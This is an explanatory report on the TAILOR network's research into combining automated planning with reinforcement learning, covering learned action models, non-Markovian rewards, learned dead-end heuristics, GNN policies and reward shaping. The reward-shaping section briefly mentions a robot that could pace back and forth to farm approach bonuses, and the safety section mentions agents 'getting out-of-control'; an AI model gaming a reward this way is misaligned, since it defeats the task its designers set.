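# Agents that learn and decide how to act: the TAILOR network's research on planning and reinforcement learning

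## What TAILOR asked about agents that learn and decide how to act

TAILOR was a European research network that worked on the scientific foundations of trustworthy artificial intelligence from September 2020 to August 2024. The European Union funded it through Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. Part of the network studied autonomous agents, which are robots or programs that choose their own actions, and tried to combine two traditions that had developed mostly separately. Automated planning uses an explicit model of what each action requires and changes to compute a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Reinforcement learning learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The researchers hoped for agents that learn from experience while following rules that people can set and check.

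TAILOR (2020) listed 54 partners in 20 countries, a total budget of 12 million euros and a planned duration of 36 months, with Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden as coordinator. VUB's *TAILOR*, the project record of a partner university in Brussels, gives the end date as 31 August 2024, a year later than planned. The budget averages about 220,000 euros per partner for everything the network did, so other money probably funded much of its members' research in those years. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the partners had produced more than 100 articles by February 2022, "more than 14" of them with authors from two or more partners. The pandemic had prevented the partners from meeting in person. The most reliable way to identify a TAILOR paper is by the grant number, 952215, which EU rules require researchers to acknowledge.

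TAILOR aimed to develop the foundations of trustworthy AI and to integrate learning, reasoning and optimisation. It pursued both objectives in three settings: "using AI to act autonomously in an environment", agents that live in a society of people and other agents, and tools that let non-experts build AI systems. Work package 5 (WP5), "Deciding and Learning How to Act", covered the first setting.

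### A robot with packages to deliver

Take a robot that carries packages around an office building. It can move between rooms, pick up a package and drop it. A planner needs an action model, a description of each action's preconditions and effects, and the standard simple language for writing one is STRIPS, which describes a state by facts about objects. Picking up package p in room r looks like this:

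- Action: pick-up(p, r)
- Preconditions: the robot is in r; p is in r; the gripper is empty
- Effects: the robot holds p; p is no longer in r; the gripper is no longer empty

The planner starts from the current facts and searches through the states that the available actions lead to, until it reaches one in which the goal holds. For one package the plan is obvious: go to the depot, pick up the package, go to the office, drop it. But with ten rooms and ten packages there are 200 billion possible states, even if the robot carries only one package at a time. Three short action descriptions cover all of them and work equally well for a different building or goal. A person can also read the plan and see why each step is there. The drawback is that the search is infeasible without a good estimate of which states are closer to the goal.

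Someone also has to write the model, and in classical planning every action in the model always succeeds. If the gripper slips on one attempt in five, the plan has no step for handling the slip.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need the description. The robot tries things, receives a reward (say, 10 points for a delivery, minus a little for each move), and gradually improves its policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The slipping gripper poses no special difficulty, because the robot experiences its effects during the trials. But learning takes many trials, and some of them fail, for example when a package falls down the stairs. If the policy is a neural network, it is also hard to tell why the robot turned left. And a robot that has learned to deliver packages to the office may have learned little that helps it deliver them to the laboratory.

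Decision theory provides a standard for choosing an action when outcomes are uncertain. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. If a short cut across the courtyard earns 10 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, its total is 8, so an indoor route that earns 9 for certain is better.

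Usually a choice also affects what the robot can do later. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and in which the future depends only on the present state and action. The value V of a state s, if the robot acts as well as possible from there on, satisfies

V(s) = max over a of the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) [R + γV(s′)]

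Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R is the reward for that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The courtyard was worth 8 because a failed crossing was a dead end, a state from which the robot can no longer reach the goal. Suppose instead that a failed crossing puts the robot back at the start with the package intact, and that γ is 0.9. The courtyard is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, where V is the value of being at the start, and solving for V gives about 9.8. The courtyard is now worth more than the indoor route, although its chance of success hasn't changed.

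The equation takes the probabilities and rewards as given, and nobody can solve it one state at a time for 200 billion states. So decision theory needs a model, which learning might provide, and a way to exploit the structure of the problem, which planners are good at. Planning needs learning to supply its models and decision theory to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. A learner that could use a planner's knowledge might break far fewer packages.

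### Stuck between two extremes

In WP5's founding statement, whose references stop at 2019, TAILOR described the field as "stuck between two extremes". In one, engineers program the agent's behaviour in advance, which is expensive and for some applications impossible. In the other, they rely on deep learning, which is not always feasible either and often means that people can no longer understand or trust what the agent does. TAILOR was more critical of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. It argued that such systems can handle raw, high-dimensional input without prior knowledge, but are correspondingly bad at using knowledge or producing any that would help with a related task.

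TAILOR's proposed remedy was to set the form of the agent's knowledge in advance and have the agent learn only the content from data. Planners already describe the world through objects and the relations between them. An agent can combine such descriptions to pursue new goals and reuse them on new problems, and people can query them. TAILOR saw no need for a neural network to rediscover this structure.

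Fixing the form of knowledge in advance and learning its content from data could fail, because a fixed form helps only where the world fits it. Plain STRIPS can easily represent whether a package is in a room, but it has no natural way to represent how firmly a gripper holds a soft bag, which is a matter of degree. TAILOR conceded in its general research plan that knowledge is hard to represent and even harder to acquire. Learning the content from data would make knowledge easier to acquire, but would help much less with representing it.

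WP5, which made the diagnosis, set out to build on Europe's strength in planning and knowledge representation. A footnote to the statement claims that Europe has the best scientists in the world in these fields. A group with that background will tend to find that learning lacks what planning has. The diagnosis may still be right, but it dates from before large general-purpose models became prominent. By 2022, TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* had gained a separate section on these "foundation models".

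### The four scientific tasks

TAILOR split the scientific work of WP5 into four tasks, and TAILOR put a well-known planning or knowledge-representation researcher in charge of each.

Giuseppe De Giacomo, then at Sapienza University of Rome, led the work on richer models of worlds and tasks. Suppose the delivery robot earns its reward only if it stopped at the security desk on the way. Once it is in the office with the package, its surroundings look the same whether it stopped or not, so the present state does not determine the reward. Rewards that depend on earlier events are called non-Markovian, and the MDP as defined above cannot express them unless someone adds a record of those events to the state. The task description called for "giving up Markovian assumptions" and proposed borrowing languages from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about hardware and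 software. Temporal logics, for instance, can express that one event must come before another or that a condition must hold throughout. Another aim was to produce "tolerant" plans, which work both in a reference model and in variations on it. A tolerant plan would still deliver the package if one corridor turned out to be longer than the map shows.

Hector Geffner of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona asked how an agent can get from pixels to facts. A robot's camera produces images, but a planner needs facts such as "the robot holds p". The aim was to learn such symbolic models without giving the program any symbols to start with. The task description mentions images and audio recordings as raw material. The founding statement called this problem largely unsolved and the methods of the time inadequate, and WP5's objectives single out integrating data and models through such learning as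 the major challenge. Much else depended on solving it, because the old objection to planning is that people have to write the models by hand.

Malte Helmert of the University of Basel addressed how learning could help planning and how planning could help learning. A planner could learn how to search or how to restate a problem in an easier form, and a symbolic model could guide a learner so that it wastes fewer trials. The statement was optimistic about solvers because decades of research had confined the worst computational difficulty to a set of hard instances, and most problems agents face in practice are not puzzle-like. That is plausible for an office robot, but less obviously true in a crowded warehouse where robots block each other's way.

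Paolo Traverso of Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, had the task of getting agents to notice when their model of the world is wrong, learn from failures and correct the model from data gathered while acting. For example, a robot's wheels might slip in a freshly waxed corridor, which its model didn't account for. The corrected model might combine parts written by people with learned features that no person can interpret, and TAILOR called such systems "grey-box". The stated purpose was to keep human control and oversight possible.

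Andreas Herzig and Gerhard Lakemeyer led two supporting tasks, which dealt with industry and with building a research community around the subject. The work plan scheduled a report on the scientific results for month 18 and an update for month 36.

### Why safety came first

*WP5*, De Giacomo's 2020 introduction to the work package, starts from the premise that letting an agent "self-deliberate" its behaviour, that is, work out for itself what to do, "carries significant risks". The worry is more specific in the 2022 roadmap, which refers to the agent "getting out-of-control". Neither text offers a scenario or an estimate of how likely this is. The proposed safeguards are that people should specify and oversee what the agent does, and should be able to understand and verify it.

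The techniques that De Giacomo called central come from formal methods. Given the rule that the robot must never enter the server room while carrying liquids, model checking searches a model of the robot and building for a possible run that breaks the rule. Automated synthesis computes a policy that satisfies the rule. With either technique, the guarantee covers only the model. If the server room has a second door that the model lacks, the proof is still valid, but the robot may carry liquids in. This problem is harder when an agent learns its own model, since nobody has checked the model line by line. Geffner's and Traverso's tasks therefore matter for safety as much as for competence.

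### What the 2022 roadmap added

The editors of the network's roadmap first sent a questionnaire to the work package leaders, but got too few answers to build on and turned to workshops instead. Linköping University (2022) presented the resulting roadmap that September as a guide for research funders and decision-makers. The part on acting reads like the product of workshops, a broad list with little ranking. It includes learned action models, "non-Markovian reinforcement learning", goal formation, robotics and theory of mind, here meaning an agent's ability to reason about the beliefs and goals of others.

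TAILOR's most distinctive goal was agents that turn to people when they judge a decision questionable or unethical, even though they are able to carry it out. Some machines already hand over to people when they cannot do something, as when a self-driving car returns control to the driver or a robot asks a passer-by to press the lift button. Recognising a questionable decision is much harder than detecting a failure to press a button, because the agent needs some standard of what is questionable, and the roadmap does not include one. The goal is one of the roadmap's long-term recommendations. The short-term ones include methods for integrating model-based and data-driven approaches to autonomous acting.

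The roadmap's editors argued that shared test problems and competitions had driven progress in classical planning, and they wanted similar benchmarks for agents that both deliberate and learn, especially those using deep reinforcement learning. They wrote that reinforcement learning had been "underrepresented in Europe", leaving aside DeepMind in the UK. By its own account, then, the network was strong in planning but not in reinforcement learning, the field it proposed to combine with it. The editors also saw a gap between planning theory and its use in industry.

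Decision theory hardly features in TAILOR's questions about acting, and the term appears neither in the WP5 task descriptions nor in the roadmap's section on acting. That section lists probabilistic reasoning among the contributing fields, and it mentions MDPs and best-effort synthesis once each, in a sentence about links with other disciplines. Best-effort synthesis is for cases where no strategy can guarantee success. It computes a strategy for which no alternative does at least as well in every situation and better in some. Expected value enters WP5 mostly through the MDPs that reinforcement learning is based on. The network did not ask how much risk of a broken package is worth accepting for a faster delivery.

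The editors left detailed priorities and timing to a second and final version. In December 2024, after the project had ended, AI4Europe still presented the document as the first version in its *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap* (2024). Meanwhile, TAILOR and a sister network, ELISE, had led work on a research agenda shared by the EU's AI networks, according to CORDIS. The 2024 edition of that agenda set out nine challenges, and the European Commission identifies safe and reliable foundation models as the new priority on its *Networks of Excellence* page. The older theme remained. In April 2024, five months before TAILOR ended, Heintz (2024) described the problems of trustworthy AI, including safety and robustness, as "still mostly unsolved" in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, and thought that solving them would most likely require combining model-free learning with model-based reasoning.

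## Learning a model of the world from experience

### Why the learner gets a language

The delivery robot's planner needs an action model, and the TAILOR network wanted the robot to learn one from experience. In *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning*, Bonet and Geffner (2019) preferred first-order models, which describe the world through objects and relations, to neural networks that predict what happens next. Neither has to be written by hand, but first-order models are transparent, reusable and compositional. With such a model, a planner can combine the goals "p1 is in the office" and "p2 is in the laboratory" without having seen the pair. Someone who wonders why the robot left a package behind can look up the precondition that the gripper must be empty to pick one up.

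That is a reason to end up with a symbolic model. In *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan*, Geffner (2021) argued for also fixing the model's form in advance. Many researchers hope that useful representations will emerge if a neural network has the right inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others. Geffner objected that the notion of inductive bias is often too vague to guide anyone. If the learner has to describe the data in a language with a clear meaning, such as STRIPS, generalisation comes from the language itself, since an action written with variables applies to whatever objects replace them.

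Bonet and Geffner had already tried a weaker language, with true-or-false variables and no objects. They looked for the smallest set of variables, or for variables that changed as rarely as possible, and got Gray codes, which number the states in binary so that neighbouring numbers differ in one digit. Three digits are enough for eight states, but no digit stands for a meaningful fact. Meaningful facts appeared only when the same relations had to apply to many objects and actions.

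### Searching for the simplest model

Bonet and Geffner's method starts from a graph of a small puzzle. Each node is a state, and each edge is a transition labelled with a type of action, such as "move" or "pick". The nodes contain no information about the states. The method must find objects, predicates (properties and relations, such as "is held") and action descriptions that generate a graph of the same shape.

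They translated the task into logical formulas for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true or false values that satisfy a formula. Since nobody knew how many predicates the model would need, each combination of sizes required its own formula. Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, had 19,050 combinations, and they tried a random tenth of them. For the Tower of Hanoi with three discs, only one of the 639 formulas they tried produced a model, but that model also worked with four discs and with four pegs.

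This work predates TAILOR, but the TAILOR grant supported its sequel, *Learning First-Order Representations for Planning from Black-Box States* (2021). In it, Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues used a more expressive logical language, which cut the number of solver calls from thousands to at most ten. Their method also didn't require a complete graph. With 60% of the transitions in the Tower of Hanoi, all ten runs produced models that worked on larger versions of the puzzle, but with 20% none did.

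Scale remained the obstacle. The largest graph from which they learned a model had 88 states, and a Blocksworld graph with 125 states hit the two-hour limit. Later work by Geffner's group reported that such solvers could handle at most a few hundred states. A learner doesn't need to see all 200 billion states of the office, because a small example can be enough. But three blocks were too few, because the models the solver found were provably the simplest and still failed with more blocks.

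### SIFT: learning from actions alone

Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, replaced the solver with a much cheaper test. Their paper first appeared in November 2024, three months after TAILOR ended, and acknowledges European Research Council and German funding but not TAILOR's grant. Their algorithm, SIFT, takes traces that list the actions and the objects involved, with no information about the states between them. One of their examples is

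pick(o1, c), move(c, c′), drop(o1, c′), pick(o1, c′)

The agent picks up object o1 in cell c, carries it to c′, drops it and picks it up again. SIFT relies on one assumption, which is that an action always changes the facts it affects. Picking up a package cannot make it "held" if it was held already. So the actions that affect a fact must take turns making it true and making it false. The algorithm has four steps:

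1. Guess that there is a predicate with a certain number of arguments, and guess which actions change it.
2. For each object (or pair of objects, and so on), extract from the traces the actions that would change the fact about it. Any two neighbours in this shorter list must have opposite effects.
3. Try to label each action "makes it true" or "makes it false" without contradiction. Keep the guess if this works, and use the labels as the effects of the actions.
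4. For each action, find the facts that had the same truth value every time just before it occurred. These become its preconditions.

Suppose the guess is a predicate of one object that pick and drop change. The list for o1 is pick, drop, pick, so pick and drop must have opposite effects, which is possible, and the guess passes. A person would call this predicate "held" or "not held", since the labels can be swapped. If the guess is instead that only pick changes the predicate, the list is pick, pick. Pick would then need to have the opposite effect to itself, which is impossible, so the guess fails.

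A predicate that only the drop action changes is also consistent with the trace, because the trace contains just one drop. If the agent drops o1 again, the predicate is no longer consistent. The learner can reject a wrong guess only when the data contradict it, so it needs sufficiently varied traces.

Each test takes little time, but the number of guesses could be very large. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, an action could affect a predicate with two arguments in 14 ways. Each guess is a non-empty set of these ways, so there could be 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 guesses. SIFT reduces this to 12 by first sorting the objects into types according to the positions they occupy in the actions, which separates balls from rooms.

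Gösgens and colleagues proved that some finite set of traces is always enough to recover a model equivalent to the true one, provided the traces can also record when two states are the same. They had no general way to tell whether a given set is enough, and suspected the question may be undecidable.

### Experiments and dead ends

The researchers tested SIFT on 14 versions of standard planning problems. For each version, they generated five random traces and learned a model from them. They then checked whether the model allowed the right action sequences and ruled out the wrong ones on a different, usually larger problem. They averaged the results over 25 runs. In 12 of the 14 versions, the models learned from traces of 25 to 800 actions passed every check.

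The researchers had chosen roughly the shortest traces that gave perfect scores. The 100% therefore shows how little data can be enough, but not that an agent would know when to stop collecting it. This objection applies less to the tests of scale. SIFT processed the complete state graph of the 8-puzzle, with 483,840 transitions, in a little over three hours. It also processed a larger graph for a logistics problem. Given complete or partial state graphs, it passed every check in all 14 versions.

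With plain traces, Grid scored 0% and Sokoban 4%, even though each trace was 10,000 actions long. In Sokoban the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Random exploration soon reaches such a dead end, and the remaining thousands of actions add little. When the researchers gave Sokoban a pull action and Grid an action that relocks an opened cell, both scored 100% from traces of 300 and 800 actions.

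Gösgens and colleagues concluded that the difficulty was in sampling, not in learning. That fits Sokoban, but they also showed that no plain traces, however well chosen, can be enough for Grid. Each lock opens only once, from one neighbouring cell, and the trace doesn't show that opening it from another cell would have led to the same state.

The partial state graphs avoided both problems because they branched out from the starting state and recorded when two routes led to the same state. This is easy in a simulator, which can return to the start after every mistake. A robot that drops a package down the stairs can't start over, and its designers usually can't give it an action that undoes the fall. Random exploration therefore works worst when mistakes are permanent, although a good model would be most valuable in those cases.

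SIFT also doesn't allow for the gripper that slips on one attempt in five. After a slip, the robot would try again, the trace would contain two picks in a row, and the test would reject the correct predicate "held". The researchers suggested rejecting a guess only after several traces contradict it, but left this for future work.

### Actions that leave things out

SIFT's traces are somewhat artificial, because whoever writes them must already know a good deal about the model that the program is supposed to discover. A STRIPS action has to list every object whose facts change, so sliding a tile means naming the tile, its old position and its new one, whereas a person playing the puzzle just presses "up".

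*Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) lets the actions omit any object that the situation determines. Its algorithm, SYNTH, recovers the missing objects by building descriptions that fit exactly one object in every recorded state. For "up" in the tile puzzle, it finds the empty cell, then the next cell in the direction of the move, then the tile in that cell. On average the traces named half as many objects as full STRIPS actions would, and the learned models passed all checks in 14 domains, including Grid and Sokoban, which were each learned from a single random trace. However, SYNTH must be given the states and the predicates that describe them.

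SIFT invents predicates but needs complete actions, while SYNTH completes actions but needs to be given the predicates. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) combines them in a loop called SYNTH+, which invents a predicate, uses it to identify objects missing from the actions, and uses those objects to invent further predicates. For example, from actions of the form "move to c′", it can learn a predicate for the agent's position, which is true of one cell at a time. It can then infer the cell where each pick takes place, even though the trace doesn't mention it. SIFT+ is the version that is given no facts.

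The researchers proved that the method recovers an equivalent model from suitable traces under three main conditions:

- Every action changes the facts it affects, as in SIFT.
- The agent can always get back to the starting state.
- The missing objects and unseen predicates do not depend on each other in a circle, so that the algorithm can learn them one at a time.

The second condition excludes dead ends. It is sufficient but not necessary, and the algorithm learned some problems that violate it. The third condition is easier to meet if the agent sees some of the facts, and for many predicates, seeing the facts about nearby objects is enough. A robot in a building could then learn from seeing only the room it is in.

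SIFT+ passed every check in 14 test domains, using traces that named 55% of the objects on average, and SYNTH+ passed every check in three more. The researchers had removed only information that the algorithms could in principle recover, so these results confirm the theory more than they test its limits. The traces also recorded when two states were the same, which plain traces do not. Recovering the missing information was slow. On Driverlog, a problem about drivers and trucks, SIFT took about 11 minutes in total with full actions, while SIFT+ took 31 hours for the learning alone.

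### How far this is from pixels

TAILOR wanted Geffner's task to start from raw data such as images, and *Task 5.2*, the task's description, listed generative models as one way to do this. But none of the algorithms above takes images as input.

| Method | What the learner receives | What it finds | Largest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver-based learning | States without content, linked by types of action | Objects, predicates, action descriptions | 88 states |
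| SIFT | Actions with all their objects | Predicates, action descriptions | 648,648 transitions |
| SYNTH | Actions with some of their objects, and facts about each state | Missing objects, action descriptions | 10,000 steps |
| SIFT+ and SYNTH+ | Actions with some of their objects, and few or no facts | Missing objects, other predicates, action descriptions | About 61,000 transitions |

The solver-based method came closest to starting without symbols, since it had to find even the objects. But it still needed to recognise whether two states were the same, and Bonet and Geffner left linking symbols to images for later work. SIFT is faster partly because it is given more information. Its traces name the actions and identify each object, so a robot would have to recognise package o1 as the same package after carrying it across the building, which is a large part of the problem of learning from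 camera images.

Elsewhere, Asai and Fukunaga developed LATPLAN, a system that learns a planning model from images of states. But as Gösgens and colleagues pointed out, the model has no objects or relations and doesn't carry over to other state spaces. Jansen and colleagues left open whether their approach could learn the rules of Atari-like games from pixels. They expected to need a richer language than their extension of STRIPS, because an object in such a game covers many pixels and the agent never observes it directly. Work since TAILOR has made a lot of progress on inventing predicates, but much less on finding objects in raw perception.

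Even the invented predicates need interpretation. SIFT produced 26 for the 8-puzzle, where a human-written model has two that change. They are correct but mostly redundant, and they have no names. The researchers worked out that one of them meant "the blank is right of me". People can inspect such a model, but they can't use it to answer their questions until someone has interpreted its predicates.

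### When the present observation is not enough

All these methods assume that the right facts about the present determine what an action will do. The robot that earns its reward only if it stopped at the security desk breaks this assumption if its observations include no fact about the stop. Brafman and De Giacomo proposed a model for such cases in 2019, the regular decision process. It adds a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of memory states that it updates after each event. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, define it by four parts:

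- a finite set Q of memory states
- a starting state q₀
- an update rule δ(q, a, o), which gives the next memory state after action a and observation o in memory state q
- probabilities e(q, a)(o) of observing o after action a in memory state q, where o can include the reward

The robot's memory has to record its location, whether it has the package, and whether it has stopped at the desk. Being in the office with the package then corresponds to two memory states, and the robot is rewarded for delivery in only one of them.

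Once the agent has the automaton, it can treat the memory states as the states of an ordinary MDP. The probability of moving from q to q′ under action a is

P(q′ | q, a) = sum of e(q, a)(o) over all observations o for which δ(q, a, o) = q′

The standard methods for MDPs then find a policy. Learning the automaton is the hard part, because the agent sees only actions and observations. Two histories can share a memory state if the same future actions lead to the same observations with the same probabilities. A learner can therefore start with a separate state for each history and merge those whose futures look alike in the data. If delivery is rewarded in 90% of runs after a stop at the desk and in 10% without one, a few dozen runs are enough to detect the difference, but detecting a difference between 51% and 50% takes tens of thousands.

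### What the guarantees depend on

*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021) provided a guarantee for this kind of learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ (here a number, not the update rule), the learner finds, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. "Efficient" means that the effort grows only polynomially as ε and δ shrink or the process becomes more complex. De Giacomo, who led TAILOR's task on richer models, wrote a sequel with Ronca and Licks, *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022). It covers any way of sorting histories into finitely many states that preserves how the process behaves.

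Both papers build on results about learning probabilistic automata, and the guarantee depends on similar conditions. A finite memory must be enough, the agent must reach the relevant memory states often enough, and those states must lead to noticeably different futures. The guarantee doesn't limit the damage the robot does while it is still learning. The memory states are not built from objects and relations, so an automaton learned in one building is of little use in another.

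Later work learns from existing records, which avoids new accidents. According to Murjani and Patel, Cipollone and colleagues gave the first provably efficient method for this in 2023. The method works only if the policy that produced the records makes the memory states distinguishable, and the amount of data it needs grows without limit as the differences between the states shrink. Its measure of these differences can shrink exponentially as the number of memory states grows. Deb and colleagues replaced that measure with a less fragile one in a 2024 preprint, which became a 2025 conference paper. Ronca contributed to both studies.

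Neither method offers a way to check whether a given policy satisfies the requirement. Murjani and Patel, who work at Nirma University in India and at Google, showed how much this matters. Suppose all the records come from a robot that always stops at the desk. A model in which the reward depends on the stop and a model in which it doesn't can predict exactly the same records. No number of further deliveries with the stop would help to choose between them, but a few deliveries without it might. The researchers proved the general result and checked the proof by computer. They also showed that the problem can persist even if the policy visits every memory state.

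The algorithm takes two candidate models and a policy, and determines whether data from that policy could ever separate the models. If not, running the algorithm with other actions allowed finds an experiment that would. In three of the four small test environments, the 2023 requirement was not met under the original policy, but was met each time the experiment was added. Random exploration did just as well in these environments, because the missing experiments were only two to four steps long. In a corridor where the agent had to take eight particular steps and was limited to five runs, the planned experiment gave about 50 times as much evidence as random exploration, measured on a logarithmic scale.

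The method needs someone to supply the two candidate models, so it can't establish whether only one of all possible models fits the records. It also doesn't check whether the experiment is acceptable. To learn whether the stop at the security desk matters, the robot has to skip it, which people may have forbidden.

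## Using learning to speed up planning, and planning to guide learning

Even with a correct action model, the delivery robot's planner needs a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. The number of undelivered packages is a crude heuristic. Many planners derive a better one automatically by solving an easier version of the problem in which facts never become false. For example, once the robot has been in the depot, it counts as being there for ever. This makes a plan easy to find, and the planner uses the length of that plan as its estimate.

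In the easier version of the problem, facts never become false, so nothing runs out. In Spanner, a standard test problem, an agent walks one way down a corridor, collects spanners and tightens nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once, but in the easier version a used spanner stays usable, so one is enough for every nut. The heuristic therefore does not detect that an agent that has walked past too many spanners is in a dead end.

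### Learning to recognise dead ends

Ståhlberg, Francès and Seipp worked on this weakness in *Learning Generalized Unsolvability Heuristics for Classical Planning* (2021), with support from TAILOR's grant. Their heuristic predicts only whether a state is a dead end and doesn't estimate distance. TAILOR's roadmap cites the paper as its example of learned heuristics, and the paper won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, one of the main AI conferences.

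The researchers took problems small enough to explore completely and labelled each state as a dead end if the goal could no longer be reached from it. Their program used the action model's predicates to generate tens of thousands of candidate features, such as whether there are more objects of one kind than of another. A learning algorithm then looked for a simple formula that separated dead ends from other states. Like a STRIPS action, the formula names no particular objects, so it applies unchanged to larger problems.

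For Spanner, 392 states from 18 small problems were enough to learn a formula for recognising dead ends. Under this formula, a state is a dead end if the loose nuts outnumber the unused spanners that the agent is carrying or can still reach. The formula is provably exact for Spanner problems of any size. The best of nine standard heuristics recognised 31% of the dead ends in the test, but it is usually too slow to use. The others recognised at most 13%.

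Results were more mixed when the researchers compared three learning algorithms on six domains (classes of problems with the same actions). All three classified every test state correctly in Spanner and Hiking. In Nomystery, a decision tree found 92% of the dead ends, but 35% of the states it flagged as dead ends were solvable. A more cautious algorithm raised fewer false alarms but found only 12% of the dead ends.

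False alarms matter more than misses, because a planner that discards a solvable state may lose the only plan. *Combining Policies and Heuristics for Classical Planning*, a student poster by Musayev that Seipp co-supervised, avoids this by moving suspected dead ends to the back of the queue. A suspected dead end with an estimated distance of 7 comes after an unsuspected state with 10. The 2021 paper tested the formulas on labelled states from small problems, not inside a planner, so it showed how accurate they are but not how much time they save.

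### Policies that need no search

With a good enough heuristic, an agent could reach its goal by repeatedly moving to a state with a lower value. Suppose a gripper has to clear a block by removing the n blocks on top of it, and let H be 1 if the gripper is holding a block and 0 otherwise. Then V = 2n + H is such a heuristic. With three blocks on top and an empty gripper, V is 6. It falls to 5 when the gripper picks up the top block, to 4 when it puts that block on the table, and eventually to 0. The same function works for a tower of any height, so the rule "always lower V" is a general policy, one that solves every problem in a class without search.

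Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, another paper funded partly by TAILOR, learned such functions with graph neural networks (GNNs). Their network computes V for a state as follows:

1. Each object starts with a list of 64 numbers.
2. For every true fact, such as "p is in r", a small network takes the lists of the objects involved and sends a message back to each of them. There is one small network per predicate.
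3. Each object updates its list using the messages it received. Steps 2 and 3 run 30 times.
4. A final network combines the lists of all the objects into a single number, V.

One small network handles all the "is in" facts, however many packages there are, so the whole function accepts problems of any size. The agent still needs an action model to work out which states it can reach next.

The choice of training rule greatly affected how many problems the agent solved. The researchers required only that some next state have a value at least 1 lower than the current state's. Standard reinforcement learning methods aim for a difference of exactly 1 for the best next state, which makes V the true distance to the goal and the policy optimal. In Blocksworld, they trained on problems with 4 to 7 blocks and tested on 20 problems with 9 to 17. The looser rule solved all 20 and the stricter rule none.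 Finding shortest plans in Blocksworld is computationally intractable, so there is probably no compact rule that always finds them, but there is a simple rule that finds decent plans. Across eight domains, when the agent was not allowed to revisit states, the looser rule solved 243 of 269 problems and the stricter one 199.

The training also penalised values below the true distance or above twice that distance. The researchers had to compute those true distances for the small problems, so "without supervision" in the title needs some qualification.

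Some failures occurred because GNNs of this kind can detect only properties that can be expressed in a logic with two variables plus counting. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes carry packages between cities, the agent has to know whether a package is in the right city. To find out, it must follow a chain from the package to its truck, then to the truck's location, then to the city, which takes a third variable. *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) had already reported that this limit explained where an earlier version, trained on true distances, succeeded and failed. When the researchers added facts that summarised the chain, the number of solved Logistics problems rose from 17 to all 28, although the plans were still more than five times as long as necessary.

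Distance is a second limit, because 30 rounds of messages can't measure a path longer than 30 steps. Extra facts help here too, but a map with 100 locations needs 10,000 of them, and someone has to work out which facts are missing. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) explores making the learned policies themselves more expressive instead.

The same three researchers then trained such policies by reinforcement learning in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025). They had first presented this work, also supported by TAILOR, in 2023. One part of the network, the actor, gives each possible next state a probability, and another, the critic, estimates the remaining distance to the goal. If a step turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that step more likely. Depending on the variant, the policies solved between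 79% and 88% of 220 test problems, with perfect or nearly perfect results in six of ten domains.

The researchers argued that switching to another learning algorithm wouldn't have fixed the remaining failures. After they added the missing fact about cities in Logistics and rewarded the chance of reaching the goal instead of the shortest route, the policy solved all 22 problems, with plans about 11% longer than optimal. In Spanner, the policies failed when there were more nuts or spanners than in training, apparently because training had sampled too few dead ends. With exact values in place of the critic's estimates, the policies solved every test problem, but computing exact values is feasible only for small training problems. The researchers reported no comparable success in Grid, a domain with locked doors. A policy that passes every test still lacks a proof, unlike the formula for dead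 ends in Spanner.

### Using a simplified model to guide the learner

The opposite direction starts from a learner that gets too little feedback. If the delivery robot earns a reward only on delivery, it learns nothing useful until it first delivers a package by accident. Reward shaping adds a small bonus or penalty to each step. Naive bonuses can backfire, since a robot that earns a point whenever it approaches the office may walk back and forth for ever. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to avoid this by calculating the bonus for a step from state s to state s′ as

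F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is a number that is higher for more promising states, and a planner can supply it by solving a simplified model. For example, let γ be 0.9 and let Φ be minus the distance to the goal on a simple floor plan. A step from distance 3 to distance 2 adds 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 to the reward, and a step from 3 to 4 adds 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6.

Over a run of n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

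[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term except the last. At the goal Φ is 0, so a robot that starts at distance 3 collects a total bonus of exactly 3 by getting there. The direct route earns 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which after discounting is 1.2 + 0.99 + 0.81 = 3. A detour through distance 4 also earns 3 in total. Even endless wandering within the building earns 3 in the limit, because γⁿ shrinks to zero. The bonuses therefore don't change which policy is best, but they let the robot learn sooner whether it is going the right way.

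This no longer holds when a time limit cuts the run short, because the last term doesn't vanish. After two steps from distance 3, a robot at distance 1 has collected 2.19, while one at distance 5 has collected −1.05. Finishing near the goal may therefore earn more than a risky attempt to reach it. The usual fix is to set Φ to 0 wherever the run stops, but then all failed runs have the same total, so the learner can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

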